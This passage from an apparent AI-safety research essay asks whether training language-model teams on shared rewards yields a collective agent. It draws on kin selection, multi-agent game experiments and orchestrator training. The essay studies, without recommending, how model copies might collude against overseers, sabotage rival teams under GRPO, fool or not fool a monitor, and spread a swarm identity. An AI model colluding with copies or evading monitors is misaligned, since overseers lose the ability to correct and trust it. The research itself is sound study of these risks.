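Biologists explain much of the self-sacrifice in ants and other animals by *kin selection*. A gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread even if the carrier dies, because the relatives may carry it too. A comment under *Eight claims* quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's arithmetic for a rare gene that makes people jump into a river to save a drowning child. If the rescuer has a one in ten chance of drowning, each rescue loses 0.1 copies of the gene on average. If the child is the rescuer's brother or sister, the child has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene, so these rescues save five copies for each one lost. The ratio is 2.5 to 1 for a nephew and 1.25 to 1 for a first cousin. For a first cousin once removed it is about 0.6 to 1, so more copies are lost than saved.

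The general condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is that helping spreads when

$$r\,b > c$$

where $b$ is the benefit to the relative, $c$ the cost to the helper and $r$ how closely they are related. For two copies of one model, $r$ is 1, and the rule becomes $b > c$. This is the condition under which a team reward favours worker A's help. A's sharing has a benefit of 0.7 and a cost of 0.5, so it pays if $r$ is above 0.71. Two siblings with $r = 0.5$ would keep their findings to themselves, and two copies would share. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) build a reward of this kind directly. They assign each agent a genotype and model its reward on inclusive fitness, which counts the success of agents with the same genes as well as the agent's own. A plain team reward is the extreme case in which every teammate counts in full.

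The analogy holds in one important respect. No selfish lineage can spread inside a team with shared weights and a flat advantage. In a group of animals, a free-rider can accept help without giving any and leave more offspring than the helpers, even while the group suffers. In the team, if one worker withholds a finding while another shares, the update changes the weights that both will run on next time, so withholding becomes more common only if the teams in which it happens score better.

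In evolution, however, relatedness makes helping advantageous, whereas in training the reward does. Identical weights are not enough, since copies that are scored individually learn to withhold findings from each other. They are also unnecessary, since agents with entirely separate weights learn to share if they all receive the team score.

Instances don't reproduce, either. The run that scored 10 points ends with its task, just like the run that scored 3. Gradient updates are also unlike births and deaths, because they slightly shift many probabilities in one model, and the model learns from failed rollouts with a negative advantage as well as from successful ones.

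A developer's choice of which model to copy and run is closer to reproduction. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that because human minds running as software would be easy to copy, evolutionary pressure would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. On the forum LessWrong, Alex Altair and Kaj Sotala attribute most of the advantage to the ease of duplicating minds and preserving those with useful traits. Shulman's January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the case to intelligent programs in general. This pressure can exist without a team reward, because a developer who keeps the model whose teams finish the most work favours cooperative dispositions wherever they came from.

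Kin selection is also a better guide to behaviour than to motives. Ngo (2020) remarks in *Multi-agent safety* that evolution did not make people pursue genetic fitness itself, because the concept was too abstract for their motivational systems to pick up easily. People love their children instead. By the same reasoning, copies trained on a team reward might reliably help each other without having the team's result as their goal.

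### Other motives that fit the same training

Even a perfect record of teamwork in training would not establish a model's motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several motives that lead to about the same behaviour during training. A model might want a high reward for the whole attempt, or want the trainer to reinforce its present action. It might want developers to deploy it, or go along with training for the sake of some long-term aim. It might also have no single aim, but a mix of drives that together produce good performance. If the only reward comes at the end, the first two motives lead to exactly the same choices.

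A team reward extends this overlap to the whole team. Redwood Research defines an episode as all the actions that share a reward, and notes that these may come from different transcripts. An agent that cares only about reinforcement for its own next action will therefore help its teammates in training just as an agent that values their joint result would. A defender of the argument can reply that training reinforces a broadly useful goal in more situations than a narrow habit, which favours one simple goal. Redwood Research makes a similar point about reward-seeking. But "get my action reinforced" is about as simple and broad as "help the team", so simplicity favours neither goal.

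Role-following is a more ordinary alternative, and I think the most serious one. A worker with a good brief can earn the full score by carrying it out. The extra effort of working out what the council needs, and whether the brief meets that need, wouldn't improve the result. Redwood Research doubts that training produces schemers for a similar reason, which is that thinking that never helps in training may fade. But a worker's thinking about the team's goal sometimes does help. An orchestrator might forget to ask whether the depot's power connection can charge forty buses at once, and a worker that knew the report's purpose could notice. We should therefore expect complete briefs to produce role-followers, and vague briefs or unreliable teammates to push workers towards representing the team's goal, though a worker can represent a goal without valuing it.

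A related objection is that the model need not adopt its reward as a goal. Ngo argues in *Multi-agent safety* that agents trained among other agents will get many of their motives from interacting with each other, such as motives to gather resources and build coalitions, which would have been useful in almost every situation. An agent like this cooperates well with its team as long as the team is the best coalition available. A defender of the collective-agent argument could accept this, because the copies would still cooperate much of the time, but their cooperation would be conditional on the terms.

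Conditional cooperators could still collude against their overseers. Redwood Research sees a free-rider problem in this, because each participant bears its own risk of discovery while all may receive the same payoff. But it doesn't find the problem very reassuring. Whoever ended up in control of the reward could repay the others while giving up almost nothing, so even slight regard for them would be enough reason to do it.

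Most of a model's training happens outside the team. It learns from an enormous amount of human writing and usually from reinforcement learning on tasks it does alone, where it may have learned to help anyone who asks. Ngo doubts that a little late fine-tuning can replace motives from long earlier training, because an agent can keep its old motive and simply infer that obedience serves it for now. He was worried about safety training that follows multi-agent training, but the same reasoning applies to a short period of team training at the end. The argument for a collective agent therefore gets stronger as team training makes up more of the total. The team's scores can also be explained without new motives, since Zeng and colleagues' copies did as well after training alone.

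Copies could also start acting as a collective in the middle of a conversation. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* (2026) cites work by Douglas and colleagues in which language models identified variously with their weights, their instance or their persona. Talking to a user who had a view on what the model was could change which one it identified with, and this affected its behaviour. If one copy calls itself part of a swarm, a copy that reads the message may adopt the idea and pass it on, making the idea self-reinforcing. The post suggests that training as subagents could make models more prone to this. Talk of "the collective" is therefore weak evidence about the effect of team rewards, unless copies without team training still identify as individuals in the same conversation.

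A trainer might be able to separate the motives deliberately. *Multi-agent safety* proposes putting human instructions into the training environment, giving large rewards for obeying them, and making them conflict often with what the agents already want. In a team, some instructions would have to go against the team's result. A reader objected that agents might learn to obey as a means to their existing aims, which would leave the ambiguity in place. In the introduction to *Shaping safer goals*, the series that contains the proposal, Ngo calls its techniques speculative brainstorming.

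### How far the collective would extend

A team reward covers one team on one task, whereas the argument's conclusion is about copies wherever they meet. Redwood Research uses the term *terminal allies* for actions that work towards the same thing unconditionally. If an agent wants reward on its episode, its terminal allies are the actions that share that reward, which excludes those of a copy in another team.

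GRPO can even make other teams rivals. Suppose that four bus teams, each made of copies of the same model, score 3, 5, 6 and 10 on the same request. The mean is 6, so the team with 6 points has an advantage of zero. If that team could reduce the best team's score from 10 to 2, the mean would fall to 4, and its own advantage would rise to +2 before division by the standard deviation. Redwood Research points out that GRPO would reinforce such sabotage if a rollout found a way to do it. Trainers normally keep rollouts apart, so the models don't learn to help or harm other teams.

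Redwood Research expects a reward-seeking monitor to report a misbehaving copy of itself, because the monitor gains nothing by hiding the misbehaviour. This only works if the trainer rewards the monitor separately from the team it watches, and if the misbehaviour is obvious enough for the developers to recognise.

However, a copy may have no good way to tell which agents are on its team. Messages from copies outside the team read much like messages from teammates, and there may be nothing in the context to show who shares the score. If every copy a model meets in training is a teammate, the rules "cooperate with agents that sound like me" and "cooperate with the agents named in my brief" earn the same reward, but only the first would lead the model to cooperate far beyond its team.

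Another objection is that a firm can pursue profit with employees who care mainly about their wages, and a team could work the same way. A defender can fairly reply that employees don't fully adopt the firm's goal because they have rent to pay and a life outside work, and an instance has neither. But a worker without private interests doesn't necessarily adopt the firm's goal. It may have no strong aims of its own and simply follow its instructions.

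A group can also be harmful even if each of its members is harmless. In 2026, Anthropic warned that benign quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted collective results. Ngo similarly argues that the trouble for chimpanzees came from millions of humans with a shared culture, not from one clever human.

### Separate weights and frozen workers

Training still favours A's help when each role has its own weights, and it doesn't favour a selfish version of any role, because the team's score is the only score a role gets. But a maintenance worker whose weights were trained only on maintenance briefs has had little chance to learn what the whole report is for, so role-following becomes more likely. If a developer moved it to another role, it would bring only what it had learned doing maintenance.

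When the workers are frozen, the argument applies only to the orchestrator, which may learn to sacrifice a worker's section for the sake of the report, or to write briefs that get workers to abandon an unpromising line of research. The team can look very much like one agent, because one instance plans and the others carry out the plan. But the workers stay unaffected only as long as they come from an older model. If a developer later uses copies of the trained orchestrator as workers, those copies will share any attachment to the team's result that the orchestrator acquired.

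### What the rival accounts predict

Donald Hobson, commenting on *AGIs as collectives*, suggested telling one AI from several by cutting every cable between two groups of computers and seeing whether both halves still work towards something. A version of this test suits a team of language models, since a member that holds the team's goal should keep pursuing it when nobody is left to give instructions. Another test is to give a member forged orders. Some parasitic ants raise workers stolen from other colonies, and these workers serve the colony that raised them, as one would expect if they follow signals. The table gives the predictions for a worker from a team-trained model.

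| Unfamiliar situation | Collective optimizer | Role-following | Conditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy has its own score, and helping another copy lowers it with no prospect of repayment | Helps if the group gains more than the helper loses | Helps if a message or its role asks for it, whatever the group gains | Doesn't help |
| The connection to the teammates fails halfway | Goes on working for the joint result and takes over missing parts | Finishes its brief, then waits or stops | Stops once nobody can check or repay its work |
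| Nobody has assigned a necessary part of the task | Does it unasked | Leaves it undone | Does it if it will benefit |
| A stranger sends harmful orders that look like the orchestrator's | Refuses once it sees the harm | Obeys | Obeys if the terms are better |
| A second team of copies, with its own score, asks for help | Helps only if its loyalty extends to all copies | Does what its instructions say about outsiders | Trades help for help |

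The first row bears on the dispute over why OpenAI's agents gave up their own scores in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. It also distinguishes an agent that pursues reward from one that learned a habit of helping. The reward-seeker should stop helping once it understands that it is scored individually, while the agent with the habit may well continue. But a model may not believe the test's description. Redwood Research notes that some reward-seekers might act as if they were in training whatever the evidence. A model trained on team rewards could therefore keep helping because it expects the team score to count.

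These tests need to compare the team-trained model with both the same model before team training and a copy trained alone with the same amount of computation. If all three help equally, the team reward probably isn't why they help. If only the team-trained model helps, the tester can remove phrases such as "we" and "the swarm" from the messages and rerun the test to see how much of the cooperation came from the wording of the conversation.

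## Evidence from game-playing agents trained on team rewards

Researchers trained small neural networks to play games together for a shared reward years before anyone trained language models as teams. These agents started with random weights and knew nothing outside their game, so any teamwork they showed must have come from training.

### OpenAI Five and the price of helping

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Five copies of one network, with identical weights, each controlled a hero. In April 2019 they beat the reigning world champions 2–0. They then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

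The trainers rewarded heroes separately for much of what they did. For example, a hero earned 0.006 points for each unit of gold it gained and lost 1 point when it died, while a win gave every hero 5 points. A setting called *team spirit*, $\tau$, then mixed each hero's own reward $\rho_i$ with the team's average $\bar\rho$:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

At a team spirit of 0, each hero keeps what it earns, and at 1 all five receive the same amount. Suppose a hero gives up $c$ points so that a teammate can gain $b$. The hero loses $(1-\tau+\tau/5)\,c$ and gets back $\tau b/5$. If nothing else changes, helping pays only when

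$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{5-4\tau}{\tau}$$

Inverting this ratio gives the relatedness $r$ at which Hamilton's rule would favour the same help.

| Team spirit | Gain a teammate needs for each point given up | Equivalent relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Berner and colleagues started team spirit at 0.3 and raised it to 1.0 over the ten months of training. They wanted agents to choose the actions that were best for the whole team, but found that a lower setting made the learning signal less noisy while heroes were still learning to fight. In small test runs, agents with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest at first. Agents with a setting of 0.5 were the fastest to reach skill ratings of 150 and 175, on a scale where the version that beat the champions scored 254. Berner and colleagues hypothesized that 1.0 would be best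 late in training.

A second full training run kept team spirit at or below 0.8. Even at 0.8, a teammate's points add less than half as much to a hero's reward as the hero's own points do. The team from this run won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It had also trained on the final version of the game from the start, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team spirit, but it shows that very strong teamwork is possible without fully pooled rewards.

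Another small training run rewarded the heroes only for winning or losing. They learned far more slowly, but still reached a rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program. They seemed weaker early in a game but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end, so a single score for the joint result was enough to teach some coordination.

As the main run went on, OpenAI Five began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. This behavior is consistent with a collective optimizer, but also with five agents that had each learned which actions are rewarded when team spirit is high. The design also made the heroes close to a single agent, since they saw nearly the same 16,000 or so values at every step and the network pooled a quarter of each hero's processed observations across all five. By contrast, the workers in the bus team see only what another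 instance sends them.

### Division of labour in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used an all-or-nothing team reward in a game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated space with boxes and ramps that they could drag and lock in place. At each step, every hider gained 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, so even a well-hidden agent lost points when a teammate was visible. The seekers received the opposite reward.

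The agents shared weights, but each acted on its own observations. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters, often with each hider fetching its own box. Much later, the seekers learned to ride on boxes to get into the shelters. The hiders responded by locking the boxes during a preparation phase in which the seekers couldn't move. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The number of locked boxes grew much less than the number of hiders, perhaps partly because there were only three to nine boxes to lock.

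Teamwork wasn't necessary for most of the strategies. One hider playing against one seeker went through the same six stages of strategy and counter-strategy as the larger teams. In an open space without walls, however, games with up to three agents on each side reached four stages, while one-on-one games reached two. Agents with separate weights also reached all six stages, although they needed more games.

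In a variant of the game, three hiders had to keep two seekers away from food, and the hiders' reward was the negative of the seekers'. The hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes. The third hider followed at a distance and closed the trap only after the other two had a way out. When Baker and colleagues removed a penalty for standing near the walls, one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. This resembles a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save others, but the hider lost no reward by staying, so its behaviour doesn't show that it would have accepted a loss of its own to help the team.

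### Plain team rewards in StarCraft

Researchers developed counterfactual credit and value factorisation because they expected agents to learn poorly from a plain team reward. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, 2020) tested a much simpler method, independent PPO, on StarCraft battles in which each agent controls one unit. Every agent learned from the team reward and treated its teammates as part of the environment. The agents shared weights and a critic, which predicted future reward from what a single agent could see. This method beat QMIX, the value-factorisation method described earlier, on three difficult maps.

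In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) described those results as worse than QMIX's overall, but independent PPO compared better with QMIX in their own experiments. They tuned PPO and QMIX equally and compared them on 23 maps, and independent PPO's median win rate was at least as high as QMIX's on 21. They also tested a version of PPO whose critic receives extra information about the whole battle during training. The table gives median win rates for four of the maps.

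| Battle | Independent PPO | PPO with a central critic | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 marines against 25 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 93.0% | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 69.5% | 93.8% | 39.1% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 84.4% | 88.3% | 9.4% |

A shared reward gets noisier as the team grows, yet independent PPO won every game in its median run with 25 marines. One likely reason is that the marines share weights and all have to learn the same behaviour, which offsets the noise.

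The results depended heavily on the details of the training method. PPO limits, or clips, how far one update can change an agent's behaviour, which probably helps when every teammate is changing at once. Without clipping, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' agents did poorly on all six maps they studied. Results for the central critic also differed between the two groups. On a map called corridor, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared their 80% win rate with a reported 0% for the central-critic version, but that version won 100% of the time in Yu and colleagues' experiments. When agents fail to learn from a team reward, the implementation may therefore be more to blame than the reward.

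These agents all received the same reward, but their advantages varied over time because the critic predicted the return from each moment. This helps to show when things went better or worse than expected. A language-model team trained with one advantage for a whole rollout gets much less information about which moments went well or badly.

StarCraft may also be an easy test of coordination. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that its battles let agents coordinate in small steps, so they rarely have to make the right choice at the same moment. Independent PPO was prone to the same failure as many value-factorisation methods in a hunting game that penalises agents for acting without their partners. Coordination is also harder in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Yu and colleagues found that independent PPO did as well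 as the central-critic version with two players (24.0 compared with 23.9 out of 25) but worse with five (20.8 compared with 23.0).

### Lazy agents and hidden gifts

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) identified a common failure under a single joint reward, which they called the *lazy agent* problem. Typically, one agent does all the work and the other stays idle (*Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks*, 2021). Sunehag and colleagues attributed the problem to the agents' partial views, because an agent that can't see what its teammate did may learn from rewards that had nothing to do with its own actions.

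Idleness can also be the best choice for the team in the short run, which was Ngo's worry about retraining a collective. Suppose one agent has learned to score 8 points alone, and two skilled agents could score 10. If the second agent's first attempts get in the way and reduce the score to 6, it learns from the team reward to stay idle and never develops the skill that would have raised the score to 10.

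Sunehag and colleagues got better results by learning a separate value for each agent, particularly when they combined this with shared weights, role information and communication channels between agents. However, methods that divide up credit don't solve every such problem. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards tested several of them on the task with one key and a door for each agent. There were two agents, and each could see only the nine squares around it. An agent earned 0.5 points for opening a door, and both agents received 1 more point once both doors were open. An agent lost nothing by dropping the key after using it.

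Each method had 10 training runs, with 10,000 games in each of 32 parallel copies of the task. Whichever method was used, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With COMA, which uses counterfactual credit, and three value-factorisation methods, the agents dropped the key even less often than random agents and did badly at opening their own doors. PPO agents, with or without a central critic, opened their own doors but rarely got both open. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help.

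Once the agents could see their own previous action, those trained by a plain policy gradient, without PPO's limits on the update, learned to leave the key for each other, though not reliably. Malenfant and Richards then made cooperation more consistent by deriving a correction to the gradient that accounts for how the joint reward depends on the other agent's changing behaviour. The agents had apparently failed earlier because they couldn't connect the reward with a previous act, and memory of that act helped them do so. Selfishness is a poor explanation for the failure, since the agents gained nothing by keeping the key after opening the door.

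### Playing with strangers

If team training produced a general ability to cooperate, agents from different teams would work well together. Researchers often test this in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup in a cramped kitchen. In the version described in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), a pot starts cooking once it holds three onions, and both players receive the same reward for each soup they serve. If both players try to step onto the same square at once, neither moves.

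In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. These agents did very well with their copies. When paired with a model that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents designed to work with that model. The pattern was similar but weaker with real people. The agents that did better with people did so by adapting to how their partner played.

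Self-play rewards any convention that both players follow, even an arbitrary one. Suppose two agents score 10 points for meeting at the same corner of a square field, and 9 for meeting at a fountain in the middle. Each training run settles on a corner and scores 10. Agents from two different runs have a one in four chance of having learned the same corner, so they score 2.5 on average.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) proposes a change to self-play for this situation. The trainer identifies the game's symmetries, such as the four interchangeable corners, and rewards strategies that still work if, for example, the partner has swapped the corners around. Both runs would then choose the fountain and score 9. In Hanabi, agents trained this way coordinated better with unfamiliar partners, including people, but the method needs someone to supply the symmetries.

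Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that even this isn't always enough. If the field also had a statue worth 9 points, one run could choose the fountain and another the statue. Treutlein and colleagues proved that adding a tie-breaking rule gives an optimal solution to the formal problem. But they concluded that the formal problem must be the wrong one, because the research was meant to avoid such arbitrary rules.

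Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen. People averaged a score of 3.25 with an expert human partner. Only the agent trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions scored higher than that with the 25 people, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

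Training an agent with varied partners helps only if their goals include what the new partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with varied partners but still treated onion soup as the goal. When a person started making tomato soup, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

### Conventions or a motive to cooperate

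The results with strangers suggest that team training mostly taught these agents conventions and habits suited to their training partners. They are weaker evidence about the agents' motives. The agent that ruined the tomato soup also lost its own share of the reward, so neither selfishness nor concern for the joint score explains what it did. It probably didn't understand its partner's plan. An agent that does well with a stranger in Overcooked also needn't have a general motive to cooperate, since the game rewards both players for every soup.

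A tester couldn't distinguish the motives here by giving each agent its own score, because a game agent usually has no input that describes how the trainer scores it. If OpenAI Five's heroes had trained with a team spirit of 1 and a tester had then switched them to individual scoring, they would have played exactly as before until further training changed their weights. With a language model, a tester can tell the model that it now has its own score, although the model may not believe it.

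Language models also begin team training with concepts that game agents lack. Their earlier training text covers teams, loyalty, orders and betrayal, and they can produce thoughts such as "the council needs this report". This could make it easier for training to attach a motive to the team's result, but the models have also already learned patterns for following a role or bargaining over terms. A language-model worker can ask an unfamiliar teammate which convention to use, or write down where it left the key, so the failures with strangers and hidden gifts may be much milder in these teams.

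## Experiments that train only the orchestrator

Training only the orchestrator takes the least compute of any way to train a language-model team on its result. Moonshot AI trained the agent swarm of Kimi K2.5 this way, and two smaller projects show what an orchestrator can learn when it directs much stronger models, or when it gets credit for individual parts of its plan.

### How Kimi K2.5's orchestrator learns

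Moonshot describes its method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), in the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). The orchestrator can search, browse and run code itself, and it also has two tools for delegating. One creates a worker with a name and standing instructions written by the orchestrator. The other sends that worker a task. Several workers can run at once, and each returns a single message when it finishes.

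During training, the workers run on *checkpoints*, copies of the model that Moonshot saved earlier in training. To save computation, the trainers started with small worker models and moved to larger ones later. Only the orchestrator's own tokens enter the update. If the orchestrator is instance 1, the team's policy gradient shrinks to

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A \sum_{t=1}^{T_1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{1,t} \mid c_{1,t})\right]$$

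The gradient stays exact when the workers' tokens are dropped. The probabilities of those tokens don't depend on the weights being trained, so their terms in the gradient are zero, just as the terms for the outside world are. In training the orchestrator, a worker's report on battery prices therefore counts the same way as a web page about them.

Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the workers. It is hard to tell how much credit each agent deserves for a joint result, and training is unstable when all the agents learn at once. A brief that worked well early in training may get a different response later, so the orchestrator has to keep relearning how to write briefs. However, freezing solves the credit problem only for the workers. The orchestrator may make dozens of decisions in one rollout, and they all still receive the same advantage.

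### Paying the orchestrator to delegate

Moonshot found that orchestrators often end up doing everything themselves, which it calls *serial collapse*. This resembles the safe branch in Peshkin and colleagues' game. Delegating pays only once the orchestrator writes good briefs, and it can't learn to write them if it never delegates. PARL therefore adds two bonuses to the score for the answer:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

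The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, is the score for the finished answer. The orchestrator earns $r_{\text{parallel}}$ for starting workers, which counters serial collapse but can encourage *spurious parallelism*, starting many workers without dividing the task usefully. To prevent this, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the rate at which workers complete their subtasks. The invented scores below show how the terms interact early in training, with both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set to 0.3 where they apply.

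| Attempt at the bus report | $r_{\text{perf}}$ | $r_{\text{parallel}}$ | $r_{\text{finish}}$ | Answer only | With $r_{\text{parallel}}$ | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator works alone | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four workers with clumsy briefs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Twenty workers with pointless briefs | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

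Working alone scores highest if only the answer counts, and the pointless crowd scores highest if the trainer adds only the first bonus. With both bonuses, the four workers score highest, so the orchestrator gets practice at briefing them. Moonshot lowers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, after which delegation raises the reward only if it improves the answer. An orchestrator could probably collect $r_{\text{finish}}$ by handing out trivial subtasks, but that also stops raising its reward once the bonus is gone.

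For much of its training, the orchestrator was therefore rewarded for delegating as well as for the team's result. If a trained orchestrator delegates too readily, it may have learned to do so while delegating earned its own reward, so we could infer little from the habit about whether it learned to pursue the team's result.

PARL also puts pressure on time. Moonshot divides an attempt into stages and limits its number of *critical steps*, the length of the longest chain of work:

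$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(m_t + \max_i w_{i,t}\bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the number of critical steps and $T$ the number of stages. In stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $m_t$ steps, usually one, and worker $i$ takes $w_{i,t}$. Among the workers, only the slowest adds to $L$. If the orchestrator takes one step to start four workers that need 20, 35, 15 and 30 steps, the stage takes 36 critical steps, although the agents took 101 steps in total. Splitting the longest subtask into parts of 18 and 17 steps reduces the critical steps to 31, whereas splitting the 15-step subtask doesn't reduce them. A redundant worker adds no critical steps as long as it isn't the slowest. Liu and Xiong's objective would discourage redundant workers because it subtracts a penalty for every call.

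The training tasks favour delegation too. Many require searching a large number of independent sources, reading long documents or downloading many files, so a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. The requests never include instructions to work in parallel. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training.

### What the swarm gained

Moonshot compared the swarm with Kimi K2.5 working alone. All the scores are its own.

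| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (research questions that take many steps) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| BrowseComp, with a single agent that clears its context when it fills up | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items from many sources) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

In the first row, a single agent that overflows its 256,000-token context fails the question. In the second, the agent may discard its history and continue, and the swarm's lead falls from 17.8 points to 3.5. Much of the swarm's advantage on BrowseComp therefore probably comes from having more total context, since each worker starts with an empty context and returns only what the orchestrator needs. Moonshot itself describes the swarm as a form of context management. The large gain on the in-house benchmark is also weak evidence about ordinary work, because Moonshot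 designed those tasks to reward splitting them up.

The time savings look more robust. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a target accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 times a fixed baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that baseline. Kimi announced an even larger saving, an 80% cut in running time, on internal evaluations.

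These comparisons are between a team and a single agent, not between trained and untrained orchestrators directing the same workers, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from PARL. This matters because Zeng and colleagues' copies that had trained individually did just as well in a team. The best evidence that PARL taught the orchestrator something is that accuracy rose during training, but this was measured only on the training tasks.

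### A small model in charge of larger ones

Sakana AI's Conductor is a clearer example of training only the orchestrator, because its trainers had no way to change some of its workers. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that directs GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading commercial models in 2025, along with several open models. The Conductor writes its whole plan of up to five steps before any worker starts. The reward is 0 if a program can't read the plan, 0.5 if the plan runs but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right.

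Training was small by current standards. It used 960 problems and ran on two graphics processors, not counting those that ran the workers. Each of the 200 updates was based on 64 plans for each of four problems. Early plans contained sensible subtasks but little checking. Later plans used planners, gave more specific instructions and had workers verify each other's answers. For hard programming problems, the Conductor learned to have Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the final code. It used three or four steps on many of these problems and only one or two on simple factual questions.

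With tight limits on how much each worker could write and reason, the Conductor averaged 72.4% on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The best single worker, Gemini, averaged 64.1%, or 67.6% with five times the output allowance, and the best of four earlier methods for combining models averaged 62.1%. The Conductor's lead shrank when the workers could reason at length. On 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, it beat the best single worker by 20 points under the tight limits (66.7% against 46.7%) but by only 2.5 points without them (93.3% against 90.8%). Part of a good orchestrator's benefit therefore seems to be extra thinking, which a strong worker can also do by itself.

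A version with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same workers equally often but scored lower because of the instructions it wrote. This fits the idea that training only the orchestrator improves its skill at delegating, separately from any change in the agents' goals.

### Credit for one part of a plan

*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual credit to identify which of the orchestrator's decisions helped, which neither Moonshot nor Sakana AI does. The orchestrator writes a plan that specifies each worker's duty, the capacity of the model that runs it, and the workers whose results it reads. The reward combines success on the task with a bonus for using few tokens and a penalty for complicated plans.

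After running a plan $y$, the trainer changes a single entry to get a second plan $\tilde{y}$, runs that as well and takes the difference in reward:

$$\Delta R = R(x, y) - R(x, \tilde{y})$$

Here $x$ is the task. Suppose the bus plan lets the maintenance worker read the price worker's notes and scores 1.2, while the same plan without that link scores 0.9. The difference of 0.3 counts in favour of the link and leaves the other entries alone. Chen and colleagues turn this into a training signal with the loss

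$$-w \log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta R)\,\bigl[s_\theta(y) - s_\theta(\tilde{y})\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $s_\theta$ is the average log-probability that the orchestrator gives to the words of the changed entry in each version, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss separates the two. The weight $w$ grows with the size of $\Delta R$ up to a cap, and the trainer ignores very small differences. Reducing the loss makes the better version of the entry more likely.

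This avoids the problem that turned worker A's credit back into a private score. The trainer reuses results only from workers whose inputs stayed the same, so a worker that relied on a deleted message has to redo its work without it. The trainer also compares two scores for the whole team, and uses the comparison to train only the orchestrator.

*COLLATOR* averaged 90.7% on six reasoning and programming benchmarks, compared with 88.5% for the next best method, a fixed tree of agents. Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to measure how much each contributed.

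| Training of the orchestrator | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AQuA (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example plans | 72.9% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Then GRPO on the whole plan's reward | 83.1% | 93.4% | 85.4% |
| GRPO and counterfactual credit | 84.3% | 94.3% | 86.2% |

Most of the improvement came from GRPO. Counterfactual credit added about one point (19 more correct answers out of 1,531 on MMLU) and needed extra runs during training. It had a larger effect on token use, with the workers using 10% to 32% fewer tokens. The choice of edits may explain this reduction. Chen and colleagues' trainer deletes a link, replaces a specific duty with a generic one or switches to a weaker model, so the comparisons test only whether the team could manage with less.

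### What the workers can pick up

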